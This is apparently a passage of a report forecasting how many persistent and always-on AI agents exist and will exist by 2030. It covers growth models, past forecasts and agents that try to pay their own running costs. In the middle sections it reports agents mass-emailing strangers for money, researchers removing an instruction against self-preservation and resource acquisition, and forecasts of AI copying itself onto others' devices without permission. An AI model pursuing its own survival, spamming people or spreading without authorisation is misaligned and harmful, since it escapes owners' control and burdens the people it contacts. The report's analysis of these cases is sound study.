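The low, central and high cases for Dots assume that 2, 8 and 25 per cent of 100 million paying users have an active Dot. Even the high case, 25 million users, is below the 35 million people who use Codex and ChatGPT Work each week, which seems right because most subscribers could not get Dots until December.

ChatGPT assistants with a scheduled search also belong in this count, but OpenAI doesn't publish how many there are. The table counts them as an assumed 0.1, 0.5 or 2 per cent of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

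| Always-on agents, in millions | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 5.4 | 10.5 | 22 |
| Dots | 2 | 8 | 25 |
| ChatGPT with a scheduled job | 1.2 | 6 | 24 |
| OpenClaw and its variants | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Business agents and other products | 0.2 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 84 |

The central figure for OpenClaw is the 450,000 from the scans, rounded up. The low figure is half that, to allow for people who have lost interest, and the high figure allows for hidden installations and owners who run several agents. The last row is almost entirely a guess.

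OpenAI could make this total obsolete with one update. If it gave every paying subscriber a dot that did some background research by default, there would be more than 100 million always-on agents within a month.

The best estimate of the number of persistent generally intelligent agents is zero, because dots probably do not meet the standard for general competence. There is perhaps a one-in-ten chance that GPT-6 Astra already qualifies, in which case the count would be the number of active dots that run on it, up to 25 million.

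Nobody counts self-supporting agents, and none of the measures above would distinguish them from agents funded by their owners. There are probably fewer than 1,000 self-supporting agents, and there may be none.

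## Base rates from earlier technologies and earlier forecasts

Base rates for Muse and Dots have to come from older products, and the forecast depends heavily on which product is chosen. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users after one year and 300 million after two. ChatGPT agent, launched in July 2025, peaked at four million paying weekly users and fell below one million within months, The Information reports. If eight million dots are active at the end of 2026, there will be 24 million a year later if they grow as ChatGPT did in its second year, or two million if they decline as ChatGPT agent did.

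Forecasters call the set of past cases a reference class. Every new product belongs to several. A dot, for example, is an OpenAI product, an extra for subscribers, an app and an office automation tool. No formula determines the right class, but the cases in it should have faced similar limits on growth. Apple had to build every iPhone and find someone to pay hundreds of dollars for it, while OpenAI can give every subscriber a dot in an afternoon. The class should also include failures, which are easy to miss because few people keep records of products that disappeared. It is safest to choose the class before looking at the results, because a forecaster who expects rapid growth can find past cases that support that view.

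The choice of start date can change how long a technology seems to have taken to spread. ChatGPT reached a billion users by the summer of 2026, less than four years after its launch. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) puts Facebook's time at six years. That is right counting from 2006, when Facebook opened to the general public, but Facebook took more than eight years from its 2004 launch at Harvard.

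### How earlier technologies grew

The units in this table differ because nobody counted active users of all six technologies.

| Technology | Start | After one year | After two years | After four years | Later fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 100 million weekly users | 300 million | 1.2 billion | Still growing, but more slowly |
| Smartphones (iPhone) | June 2007 | 6 million sold | 26 million | 129 million | Smartphones became almost universal in rich countries |
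| Smart speakers (Amazon Echo first) | November 2014 | No reliable figure | 5 million Echos sold in the US | 53 million American adults own a smart speaker | Levelled off at about a third of American adults |
| Messenger chatbots | April 2016 | 100,000 bots | 300,000 | No comparable figure | Businesses kept simple bots for customer service |
| Office automation bots (UiPath) | Counted from January 2020 | 8,000 customers | 10,100 | 10,800 | Levelled off |
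| Open-source agents (Auto-GPT) | March 2023 | About 160,000 GitHub stars | More than 170,000 | Not yet four years old | Attention moved to newer agents |

OpenAI published the ChatGPT figures, and IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) collected them. The iPhone row is the sum of unit sales in Apple's quarterly results, so it includes phones that their owners had since replaced. Consumer Intelligence Research Partners estimated the Echo sales, and NPR and Edison Research surveyed ownership. Facebook announced the Messenger totals at its developer conferences. UiPath, a leading seller of office automation software, reports customers, each of which may run thousands of bots. UiPath had about 6,000 customers in January 2020, years after it sold its first software, so the row leaves out the company's fastest growth. GitHub stars are bookmarks, and a person can star a project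 without running it.

ChatGPT is the outlier in speed of adoption. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) describes language models as spreading faster than almost any earlier technology. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned, and Muse has both advantages.

Of the five technologies that are at least four years old, four were larger after four years than after two, though UiPath only just. (Messenger bots count as the failure here, for lack of a later figure.) With so few cases, Laplace's rule of succession gives a more cautious estimate than the raw 80 per cent:

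chance of success = (past successes + 1) ÷ (past cases + 2)

That comes to 5 ÷ 7, or 71 per cent. This is still too high, because all five products are famous, and products that fail in their first few months usually don't become famous. If we add ChatGPT agent and three forgotten failures, the estimate drops to 5 ÷ 11, or 45 per cent.

### How many people stay

Quettra, a mobile analytics company, found in 2015 that the average Android app lost 77 per cent of its daily users within three days of installation, 90 per cent within 30 days and 95 per cent within 90. Muse is doing well by that standard, since it still had 23 per cent of its American users after 14 days, while the average app fell to that share within three days.

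New users were far more likely to keep using Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, than any particular add-on, or "skill", for it. The analytics firm VoiceLabs reported in 2017 that someone who tried a new skill had a 3 per cent chance of using it in the second week. Bloomberg reported in 2021, from internal Amazon documents, that in some years 15 to 25 per cent of new Alexa users had stopped using Alexa by their second week. The gap is probably because owners have to remember that a skill exists, whereas the speaker is in plain sight and has everyday uses such as playing music.

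ChatGPT agent had the same problem as the skills. OpenAI wanted 10 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users to use it. It peaked at four million users, which was 11 per cent of paying users but only 0.6 per cent of all 680 million. People didn't know what to do with it or didn't know it existed, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* adds that it was slow, unreliable and open to security problems. If the fall from four million to one million took three to five months, the number of users shrank by 24 to 37 per cent a month. Monthly churn must have been higher, because new users were replacing some of those who left.

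OpenAI's next agents had a clearer purpose, and their use grew. Codex went from 5 million weekly users at the end of May 2026 to about 8 million in mid-July, according to The Next Web (2026). Use of OpenAI's agent tools rose about 2.5-fold in the week after it released its GPT-5.6 model. These figures are totals, not retention rates, so many users could still have quit. But they suggest that ChatGPT agent declined because of the product itself, not because people had turned against agents in general.

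Unlike a skill, an always-on agent can remind its owner that it exists, and it may stay active even if the owner stops opening the app.

### Exponential growth, ceilings and churn

The simplest growth model multiplies the stock by the same factor g every year:

stock after t years = stock now × g^t

The central estimate for the end of 2026 is 27 million always-on agents. If that number doubles every year, it reaches 432 million at the end of 2030. If it triples, it reaches 2.2 billion.

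No stock can grow exponentially forever, because it runs out of new users. The logistic curve adds a ceiling, K. Growth starts out nearly exponential, slows as the stock approaches K, and eventually stops:

stock after t years = K ÷ (1 + ((K − stock now) ÷ stock now) × g^(−t))

The table starts from 27 million agents and sets g at 3. The results are in millions.

| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling of 3 billion | Ceiling of 300 million |
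|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 80 | 69 |
| 2 | 243 | 227 | 141 |
| 4 | 2,187 | 1,272 | 267 |

The three curves are at most 12 million apart after one year, much less than the present uncertainty about how many agents exist, but after four years the highest is eight times the lowest. We can therefore learn very little about the ceiling from early growth, even though the outcome for 2030 depends largely on the ceiling.

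ChatGPT's history shows how extrapolating from past growth can go wrong. Its weekly users roughly tripled each year until October 2025, when they reached 800 million. Another year of tripling would have brought them to 2.4 billion, but by autumn 2026 there were only 1.2 billion. OpenAI was also too optimistic, despite having all the data. It had hoped for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but was only nearing that number seven months later, Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

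The upper limit on the number of agents can also change. Only paying subscribers can have a dot at present, and OpenAI hasn't said whether other users will get one. But the number of paying users was about 15.5 million at the end of 2024, according to a media estimate reported by IT之家, compared with more than 100 million now. A fixed limit based on the 2024 figure would have been too low by a factor of six within two years.

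Churn can hold down the stock well below any ceiling on demand. At a monthly churn of c, agents last 1 ÷ c months on average, so the earlier formula N ÷ c is the same as

stock = creation rate × mean lifetime

so 10 million new agents a month that last three months on average give a stock of 30 million. An agent that stopped last week still counts as active under the 30-day rule, which adds one more month's worth and brings the count to 40 million.

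The stock reaches this level quickly if agents don't last long. With constant churn and a mean lifetime of L months, the share of the final level that the stock has reached after t months is

share = 1 − e^(−t ÷ L)

If agents last three months on average, the number of agents reaches 95 per cent of its long-run level after nine months. From then on, 10 million new agents a month barely raise the total, because almost as many stop running.

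In practice churn isn't constant, because casual users leave early and the rest stay. Suppose 80 per cent of new agents last one month and 20 per cent last two years. The mean lifetime is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 24, or 5.6 months, so 10 million new agents a month eventually give a stock of 56 million. The long-lived fifth accounts for 48 million of them. Anyone who studied only the first few weeks would see most agents disappear and badly underestimate the final stock. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on Muse's 14-day figure.

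### The record of published forecasts

Market research firms have published most of the forecasts that count agents. The best-known one, 1.3 billion by 2028, comes from a May 2025 IDC paper that Microsoft sponsored. Microsoft (2025) put the figure on its slides. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft doubles down on agentic AI*, the company launched Agent 365, a product for managing agents, to prepare for that many of them. IDC later built its own forecasting model, described in *Agent Adoption* (2025). Gartner, which sells technology advice to companies, has made several forecasts about business agents.

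Two forecasts came from outside the research firms. Web Strategist's *Five AI Agent Predictions* predicted that agents would outnumber people, and Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* described how personal agents would fare in 2025.

| Forecast | Who made it, and who paid | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion agents by 2028 | IDC, sponsored by Microsoft | Not due |
| More than 1 billion active agents by 2029 | IDC, its own research | Not due |
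| Task-specific agents in 40 per cent of business applications by the end of 2026 | Gartner, its own research | Due this month |
| More than 40 per cent of agent projects cancelled by the end of 2027 | Gartner, its own research | Not due |
| 150,000 agents at the average Global Fortune 500 company by 2028 | Gartner, its own research | Not due |
| More agents than people, with no date | Web Strategist, whose author had invested in the start-up behind the forecast | Has not happened |
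| Personal agents struggle to find users in mid-2025 | Kokotajlo and Alexander, for a non-profit | Correct |
| Agents score 65 per cent on OSWorld in mid-2025 and 80 per cent in early 2026 | Kokotajlo and Alexander, for a non-profit | Too high both times |

IDC's own model predicts fewer agents than the forecast Microsoft paid for. A Chinese-language IDC article gives 28.6 million active agents in 2025 and 2.2 billion in 2030, or growth of 139 per cent a year. At a constant rate, there would be about 390 million in 2028, less than a third of the 1.3 billion in the Microsoft-funded forecast. IDC has not called this a revision, and the two forecasts may define agents differently. In April 2026, *Preparing for the Agent Economy* (Perilli, 2026) repeated the figure of a billion by 2029.

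The model covers only agents that businesses use, so it leaves out consumer products such as Muse. It includes assistants inside office software and agents that employees set up without writing code, which IDC expects to be the most common type by 2030. Many of these will have no memory of their own or will do nothing until somebody clicks on them. The 2.2 billion figure could therefore be much too high or too low as a count of always-on agents.

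IDC's workload figures are also hard to believe. It expects the billion agents of 2029 to carry out 217 billion actions a day and use 3.7 trillion "tokens/calls", or about 17 per action. The unit is unclear, but if it means tokens, agents on OpenRouter alone were already using about twice that total in August 2026.

Gartner's forecasts are also hard to reconcile with each other. In June 2025 Gartner expected a third of business applications to include agents by 2028. Two months later it expected 40 per cent to have task-specific agents by the end of 2026. The two releases may use different definitions, a problem Gartner itself raised in the first one. It accused software sellers of "agent washing", or relabelling old chatbots as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agents were genuine. If the definition is loose enough, the second forecast could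 come true without any new always-on agents.

Gartner's prediction of 150,000 agents per company, up from fewer than 15 in 2025, implies 75 million agents across the Fortune Global 500. Those companies employ about 70 million people, so that is roughly one agent per employee. This is plausible if companies switch on an assistant for everyone, but much less plausible for agents that they set up one by one. The average business in Salesforce's index had 13 agents in April 2026, and growth of 7 per cent a month would bring it to about 113 by the end of 2028.

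The cancellation forecast points the other way, and early evidence gives it some support. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026) describes companies trimming, pausing or dropping agent projects because of cost, risk and unclear value, while others put theirs into full use. But ITPro's main source is Anushree Verma, the Gartner analyst who presented the original forecast. A cancelled project may also have involved only a few agents. A newer Gartner forecast says 40 per cent of companies will demote or retire agents by 2027 after failures of oversight, but Exame's *40% das empresas podem desativar agentes de IA até 2027* (2026) points out that this is a share of companies, not of agents.

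Div Garg, head of the agent start-up MultiOn, predicted that agents would outnumber people. Web Strategist published the prediction in 2024 and suggested that forecasting was possible about two years ahead. Two years later, the broadest count is about one billion agents, compared with more than eight billion people. The article also predicted that every big technology company would offer a persistent agent, which has proved more accurate.

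Juniper Research's *Number of Voice Assistant Devices in Use to Overtake World Population* made a similar forecast in 2020, predicting 8.4 billion voice assistant devices by 2024, most of them smartphones. Phone makers install assistants on nearly every new phone, so a forecast like that can come true even if many owners never use theirs. Agents could likewise outnumber people even if many people never use them.

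*AI 2027* has the best record on personal agents, though it made few predictions about them. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, its team judged that personal agents had struggled to find users, as the scenario predicted, and the collapse of ChatGPT agent supports that judgment. The team also found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo and Alexander expected most people to be reluctant at first to let agents buy things unsupervised. At the end of 2026, users must still confirm every payment a dot makes through ChatGPT Wallet, Mediasat reports. The scenario's chapters on 2026 deal mainly with programming, jobs and competition with China, and contain no figure for personal agents, though Muse passed ten million accounts that year.

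Forecasts about AI have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions for the year ahead, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 made since 2018. A yearly review by jessicata on the forum LessWrong found that most of the predictions it collected about 2025 had overestimated progress. The review's sample is skewed toward overestimates because people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of progress.

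### Why market value says little about numbers

Many forecasts give the size of the agent market in dollars. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Agents Market* forecasts growth from $7.84 billion in 2025 to $52.62 billion in 2030. Enterprise DNA's *AI Agents Statistics (2026)* (2026) cites a Gartner figure of $206.5 billion for agent software in 2026. That is about four times the MarketsandMarkets forecast for 2030, so the two firms are evidently measuring different things.

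Even an agreed total wouldn't reveal the number of agents, because

market value = number of paid agents × average price

At $20 a month, $52.62 billion pays for 219 million agents. At the $2,400 a day that the median OpenAI researcher's agents cost in October, it pays for about 60,000. Free agents add nothing to the market's size, however many there are. Muse is free for most uses, and Mediasat reports that OpenAI won't charge its largest business customers extra for dots before mid-January. Falling prices can also shrink the market while the number of agents grows. If the price of an agent drops by 90 per cent and five times as many people buy one, the market shrinks by half.

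### Does cheap copying make agents different?

One objection to all these comparisons is that agents have no true precedent. Every new iPhone had to be manufactured, and every new ChatGPT user is another person. An agent is a set of notes and a share of a chip's time, and copying one takes seconds. A company could start 10,000 in a day, or agents could set up more agents. Agents could then spread faster than any earlier technology in the table.

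But websites also cost almost nothing to duplicate. Netcraft, a company that surveys the web, counted more than a billion of them at the start of 2024 but classed fewer than one in five as active. On Moltbook, the number of agents that ever posted was only about 12 per cent of the number the site had registered at its launch. In both cases, free copying increased the number created far more than the number doing anything. Keeping an agent active also uses somebody's chip time.

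Organisations adopt new software more slowly than they could copy it. A Gartner survey found that only 22 per cent of organisations had expanded AI across several business units or made it central to how they work. In November 2025, Gartner predicted that agents would outnumber salespeople ten to one by 2028, but that fewer than 40 per cent of salespeople would say agents had made them more productive. If that happens, finance departments will start to question the need for so many agents. Expert forecasts also allow for slow adoption. A panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which jessicata quotes, expected AI to assist with 18 per cent of working hours by 2030, up from 2 per cent.

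Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different parts of the same product:

active agents = owners × agents per owner

Earlier technologies are a reasonable guide to how many people and businesses will own agents, because owners still have to trust an agent with an inbox, find a use for it and pay for it, directly or through advertising. Hardly anyone wants a fourth phone, but a business may want an agent for every job it can describe, so earlier technologies are a poor guide to the number of agents per owner. A forecast for 2030 should therefore base its growth in owners on how earlier technologies spread, and allow for a small chance that the number of agents per owner rises far beyond any of those precedents.

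## Agents that pay their own running costs

The narrowest of the four counts covers self-supporting agents, which have no assigned task. An agent can carry on indefinitely only if, over time,

income + gifts ≥ model costs + hosting costs + tool costs

Gifts include an owner's top-ups, a platform's starting grant and donations from strangers. If costs are higher than income and gifts combined, the agent uses up its savings, and

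runway = balance ÷ net daily loss

An agent that has $60, costs $3 a day to run and earns $1 a day can run for 30 more days. A gift keeps it running as long as a sale of the same amount would, but an agent is self-supporting only if its earnings alone cover its costs. Tens of thousands of agents now have budgets they are supposed to earn back. The earlier estimate of fewer than 1,000 self-supporting agents is based on the assumption that gifts keep nearly all of these agents running.

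### Six agents in the OpenLife experiment

*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi et al., 2026) tested whether agents could earn enough on the open web to cover their running costs. The study started with one agent in late March 2026, grew to six, and lasted about 12 weeks. The agents used the OpenClaw harness with various models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They had persistent memory, ran their own websites and posted on X, and nobody assigned them work.

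The researchers call the budget a metabolism. Every model call reduces it, and they treat an agent that runs out as dead. Early on, the harness woke the first agent every five minutes, even at night, at a few cents a time, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. At three cents per wake-up, an agent costs $8.64 a day if woken every five minutes and $1.44 if woken every half hour. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

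None of the six agents earned enough to cover its running costs. They began with a fixed balance of $600, which ran out. They were still running in mid-June because the researchers had paid an allowance of $15 a day from 9 May. The first money any of them earned independently came on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a short book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and published. By then the allowance had come to more than $500, even if the $15 a day covered all six agents together.

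People also did much of the work that kept the agents running, including opening accounts, repairing failures and building features that the agents requested. They removed OpenClaw's standing instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources, and told the agents that they were artificial life. The agents then started far more conversations unprompted. The researchers changed several other things during the run, so they can't tell how much of the increase came from the new instructions. The extra activity brought in almost no money.

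Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. Models that are good at solving assigned problems are much worse at finding problems worth solving for their own survival. The web is also built for people, so agents run into phone checks and CAPTCHAs when they try to open accounts. Agents with their own resources are also exposed to fraud. One used an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it, and another identified a supposed marketplace for odd jobs as a scam.

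Six agents are a small sample, and their models are several generations behind the best available in December 2026. Newer models would probably make better products, but agents using them would still need customers and somebody to open the accounts.

### iLands and its emails

The start-up PawLogic tried something similar with far more agents when it launched iLands, an app in which anyone can create an agent, on 26 July 2026. The agents have lasting memories and can take jobs from people or hire one another. The app's currency is called tokens, worth about 1,000 to the dollar, which are different from the units of text that models read. An agent that runs out of tokens becomes dormant but keeps its records, according to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), so a later payment can revive it.

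On 31 July an iLands agent named Zack Addy emailed the philosopher Toby Ord. The agent had been running for 12 days and had published three pieces, which had received 22 likes and earned nothing. It gave its balance as 5,163 tokens and its spending as about 168 a day:

5,163 ÷ 168 = 30.7 days

The body of the email correctly gives the agent's runway as about 31 days, but the subject line gives 49, which would be right only if the agent spent 105 tokens a day. In dollars, the agent had $5.16 left and cost 17 cents a day to run. Earning 100 tokens a day would have cut its net loss to 68 tokens a day and extended its runway to 76 days.

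Many more emails followed. Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, received about six in two days in September. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes agents offering to do research to pay for more tokens. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received about 30 in a few days, according to MeNow's *À court de tokens, des intelligences artificielles commencent à demander du travail*. One agent told a recipient that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) describes the agents' work as useless and their emails as begging.

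Kaixin Tang, PawLogic's founder, said the company had not asked the agents to contact people, and it later added a way to unsubscribe. The agents may well have chosen the recipients and written the messages, but PawLogic gave them shrinking balances and the means to send email, so it was predictable that they would ask for money.

### Does any iLands agent earn its keep?

A few agents might pay their own running costs, because those costs are low. In a statement posted by Smith (2026), Tang put average spending at 230 tokens, or 23 cents, a day. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* describes one agent that licensed two songs for $100, another that sold its novel to a reader on Amazon, and a third that got a paid commission by emailing a philosopher. The table shows how long the money from a sale would last at different levels of spending, with the last row based on the earlier calculation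 from 2026 list prices.

| Agent | Spending per day | How long $5 lasts | How long $100 lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zack Addy | $0.17 | 30 days | 20 months |
| Average iLands agent | $0.23 | 22 days | 14 months |
| OpenLife, on its full allowance | $15 | 8 hours | 7 days |
| Half an hour a day on a top model | $4 to $44 | 3 to 29 hours | 2 to 24 days |

If the singer kept the whole $100, that one sale would cover more than a year of average spending. But iLands picked these examples from tens of thousands of agents to advertise itself. It reported 77,508 active agents on 23 October, while Lider's *Kako ubiti AI agenta u manje od dva tjedna* (2026), an article in a Croatian business weekly, put the number above 90,000 that month. If 1% of the 77,508 covered their own running costs, that would be about 775 agents.

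The low number of dormant agents is weak evidence that agents can pay their own running costs. In the September statement, Tang said iLands had more than 27,000 agents, of which 173, or 0.6 per cent, were dormant. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, enough for 13 to 43 days at the average rate. The app had been open to the public for only 46 days, so most agents were probably too new to have run out of tokens. Tang also said PawLogic was covering much of the cost. Lider describes owners asking friends to use a code that keeps an agent active for longer. Agents often choose a cheap DeepSeek model to make their tokens last.

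The agents also give each other money. PawLogic reports that one group, called Sanctuary, pooled tokens to rescue agents close to dormancy, and kept a record of debts when the platform limited daily transfers. These gifts can save a particular agent, but they can't support the population, because payments between agents cancel out when we add up the survival condition across all of them. At 23 cents each, 77,508 agents cost about $17,800 a day, and all of that has to come from customers, owners or PawLogic. Covering it through sales alone would take 178 sales as large as the singer's every day.

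### Agents with cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency is a convenient way to give an agent its own money, since a program can control a wallet with a secret key and doesn't need a bank account. In September the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted an email from one such agent in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (2026). According to the email, the agent's operator had given it a server, a wallet containing $4.75, a metered budget for using the model, and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. The operator had told it not to borrow the operator's identity, forge documents, get around identity checks or falsely claim to be human.

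This agent controlled money, but it wasn't self-supporting. Its operator had told it to make money and was paying for the model separately. It could have reached $10 and still cost more than it earned. Anyone who reports that an agent made a profit should therefore say who paid for the model and the server.

Having a wallet doesn't make an agent independent either. *Agentic wallet contracts*, a guide from the TON blockchain, describes a wallet with two keys. The agent uses one to spend the balance, while the owner keeps the other and can cut off the agent's access. Ritual, which has a commercial interest because it sells infrastructure for independent agents, says that agents still can't keep what they earn or outlive the person who runs them. That description fits both OpenLife and iLands, where people could stop any agent regardless of its balance.

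### If income exceeded costs

An agent that made a profit could pay for copies of itself. If every agent spent its whole surplus on copies, then

new agents per day = number of agents × daily surplus ÷ cost of starting a copy

If each agent earned $1 a day more than it spent, and a new copy cost $30 to set up, the number of agents could double every 30 days. A hundred agents would become 409,600 after 12 doublings, or about a year. If each agent instead lost ten cents a day, all of them would eventually stop unless somebody gave them money. A small change in income could therefore determine whether there are almost no self-supporting agents in 2030 or a great many.

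That growth couldn't continue for long, because the copies would compete for the same customers. If customers spend $1 million a day on these agents' work, that money can support about 67,000 agents at $15 a day each, or 4.3 million at 23 cents. The surplus would shrink as the number of agents approached that limit.

Competition from ordinary agents is a bigger obstacle. A person with a dot can offer the same essays or research using an equally good model, and already has a bank account and a verified identity. This should push prices down towards the cost of running the model, leaving little to pay for copies. Cheaper models won't change this much, since they lower everyone's costs. Self-supporting agents may have an advantage where customers like the idea of buying from an AI, as some of sami's readers might, but the novelty will probably fade as more agents try to profit from it.

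People may also take an agent's profits before it can spend them on copies of itself. An owner whose agent made $1 a day would have good reason to start more of them and keep the income. The number of always-on agents would rise, but the new ones would be ordinary business agents.

### Copying without paying

An agent that spread to other people's computers without permission could avoid paying for hosting, and perhaps for a model. Metaculus' *Will an AI system self-replicate on the open internet* asks whether an AI system will copy itself like a computer virus before 2030. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, a version of the question on a prediction market, gives the conditions:

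- The system copies itself to at least 50 devices.
- It doesn't depend on continued human control, though a person may release it deliberately.
- At least one of the copies runs and makes further copies.
- At least ten of the devices belong to somebody other than the main owner.

Manifold's traders put the chance at 82 per cent in the spring of 2025. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on Manifold and Metaculus, showed the same Manifold market price in June 2026. It also showed a 67 per cent chance that AI models would replicate and survive in the wild by December 2029. That figure is reasonably lower because owners and security companies would try to remove the copies.

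Forecasts on such questions can come from very few people. In July 2025, Metaculus' *Date of the first AI model capable of autonomous self-replication* (2024) had three forecasters and an estimate of May 2026. Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had 14 forecasters and a median estimate of July 2028. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes how agents had acted outside their test environments by August 2026.

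Even a confident forecast of self-copying would barely help predict the number of agents in 2030. Fifty infected devices would be enough to settle the self-copying question, but they would add at most about 50 agents to a stock already in the tens of millions. They would add none if the copies kept no memories of their own, or if the devices' owners had removed them more than 30 days before the count.

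## An estimate for 2030

Nearly every agent runs because a person or an organisation keeps it running, so the forecast starts with owners:

active agents = (internet users × share who keep an agent × agents per owner) + (knowledge workers × organisations' agents per worker)

Organisations have a separate term in the calculation because a company can set up an agent for every job it can describe. The number of knowledge workers is a proxy for the amount of office work. The calculation is original to this report. Each input has a low, middle and high value, with roughly a four-in-five chance that the true value falls between the low and the high.

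### How many people could own an agent

ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, estimates in *Global number of Internet users increases, but disparities deepen key digital divides* (2025) that 6 billion people used the internet in 2025, over 240 million more than a year earlier. There seems to be no official projection for 2030. The high value of 7.2 billion assumes that growth continues at that pace for five more years. Growth will probably slow, because the people still offline are the hardest to connect. The middle value of 6.8 billion assumes about 160 million new users a year, and the low value of 6.5 billion assumes 100 million.

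Figures for the number of knowledge workers are less reliable. Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million in the United States. 01.me uses a billion worldwide without giving a source, though its table implies about 1.4 billion by 2030. This forecast uses a billion in all three cases because the number of agents per worker is much less certain than the number of workers.

### How many will keep one

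ChatGPT is the best precedent for always-on agents. About a fifth of internet users now use it each week, four years after its launch. Muse and Dots will be just over four years old at the end of 2030. The middle value for always-on agents from all companies is 10 per cent of internet users, half of ChatGPT's present share. It is lower because owners have to trust an agent with their inbox, and because many products that start well later stall.

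The low value is 2 per cent. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half. That is 2.6 per cent of the two countries' population, though some of them have since stopped using it. The low case assumes that worldwide adoption never exceeds the level Muse reached in these two countries in that time.

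The main evidence for the high value, 30 per cent, is Meta's plan for Muse. Asianet Newsable reports that Zuckerberg told investors Meta is building capacity for Muse to serve more than a billion people "over the next few years". That would be about 15 per cent of internet users in 2030, and rivals of similar size could double the share. Gene Munster, an investor, thinks Muse could reach a billion people in less than two years. Under its AI Plus plan, China expects the "penetration" of agent applications to pass 90 per cent by 2030, according to Yicai Global's *China Enterprise AI Agent Adoption to Surge 135% a Year, IDC Reports*. But a measure like that could include anyone who occasionally uses any sort of agent.

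Early retention is good but not extraordinary. Marketing Brew compares Muse's 14-day retention of 23 per cent with an average of 16 per cent for rivals such as ChatGPT and Claude. Eric Schmitt, an analyst at Gartner, says it is too soon to tell whether shopping by agent will reach the mass market, partly because many consumers don't trust agents with a credit card. As a rough cross-check, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to provide daily companionship for 15 per cent of adults by 2030. Using an AI companion requires less trust than giving an agent access to an inbox, so an estimate of 10 per cent for agents is consistent with that forecast.

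The number of agents per owner depends on how companies divide up memory. Muse has the same memory in its app and on WhatsApp, and owners can open side chats for separate tasks (Meta's *Introducing Muse in the UK* (2026)), but it counts as one agent however many chats they open. OpenAI is moving toward several agents per owner. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse vs ChatGPT Dots* (2026) reports that it has previewed several dots working together. The middle value is 1.3, which allows for some people who own both a Muse and a dot, and the high value is 2.5.

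The estimate for organisations starts from Metaculus' *What percentage of workers will report that they use AI daily*, where 12 forecasters expected 71 per cent of workers to use AI daily in their jobs in 2029. If one in five of those workers had an always-on agent run by their employer, there would be about 0.15 agents per worker. Metaculus' *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* gives a similar number. Its 15 forecasters expected AI doing whole jobs to have replaced just under 10 per cent of workers in 2030, or about 100 million of a billion knowledge workers. Both groups of forecasters were small, and the second question closed some time ago.

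### The four counts

The table applies the formula to the two larger counts and derives the two smaller ones from the always-on total.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet users | 6.5 billion | 6.8 billion | 7.2 billion | ITU's 2025 figure, extended |
| Knowledge workers | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 01.me, unsourced |
| *Memory-keeping assistants* | | | | |
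| Share of internet users with one | 15% | 40% | 70% | ChatGPT's reach today, plus rivals |
| Assistants per user | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3 | Many people use more than one company's |
| Organisations' assistants per worker | 0.1 | 0.5 | 3 | IDC's forecast; shops that remember customers |
| **Total** | **1.2 billion** | **4.6 billion** | **18 billion** | |
| *Always-on agents* | | | | |
| Share of internet users who keep one | 2% | 10% | 30% | Muse's first weeks; ChatGPT; Meta's plans |
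| Agents per owner | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 | Muse and Dots |
| Organisations' agents per worker | 0.02 | 0.15 | 1 | Salesforce's index; Metaculus; Gartner's forecast |
| **Total** | **150 million** | **1.0 billion** | **6.4 billion** | |
| *Persistent generally intelligent agents* | | | | |
| Share of always-on agents on a good enough model, if one exists | 5% | 30% | 80% | Cost of top models |
| Chance that one exists | 30% | 60% | 85% | Time-horizon trends; Metaculus |
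| **Average outcome** | **2 million** | **190 million** | **4.4 billion** | |
| *Self-supporting agents* | | | | |
| Share of always-on agents with no assigned task | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2% | iLands' share of today's total |
| Share of those that cover their costs | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | OpenLife and iLands |
| **Total** | **75** | **31,000** | **13 million** | |

In the middle case, the number of always-on agents grows about 38-fold by 2030, from 27 million today, or about 2.5-fold a year. That is somewhat faster than ChatGPT grew after its first year, but from a much smaller base. The widest count, which includes assistants with a memory, grows only about 1.5-fold a year, roughly ChatGPT's recent pace, because so many people already have such an assistant.

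IDC expects more than a billion business agents by 2029, 40 times as many as in 2025. The middle case has 150 million always-on business agents in 2030. Both could be right, because IDC's definition is looser.

The self-supporting row is the weakest estimate. Its 0.3 per cent is iLands' 77,508 agents divided by today's 27 million always-on agents, and one popular app could change that share within weeks.

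### Does the hardware allow it?

Demand can't exceed what the chips can run:

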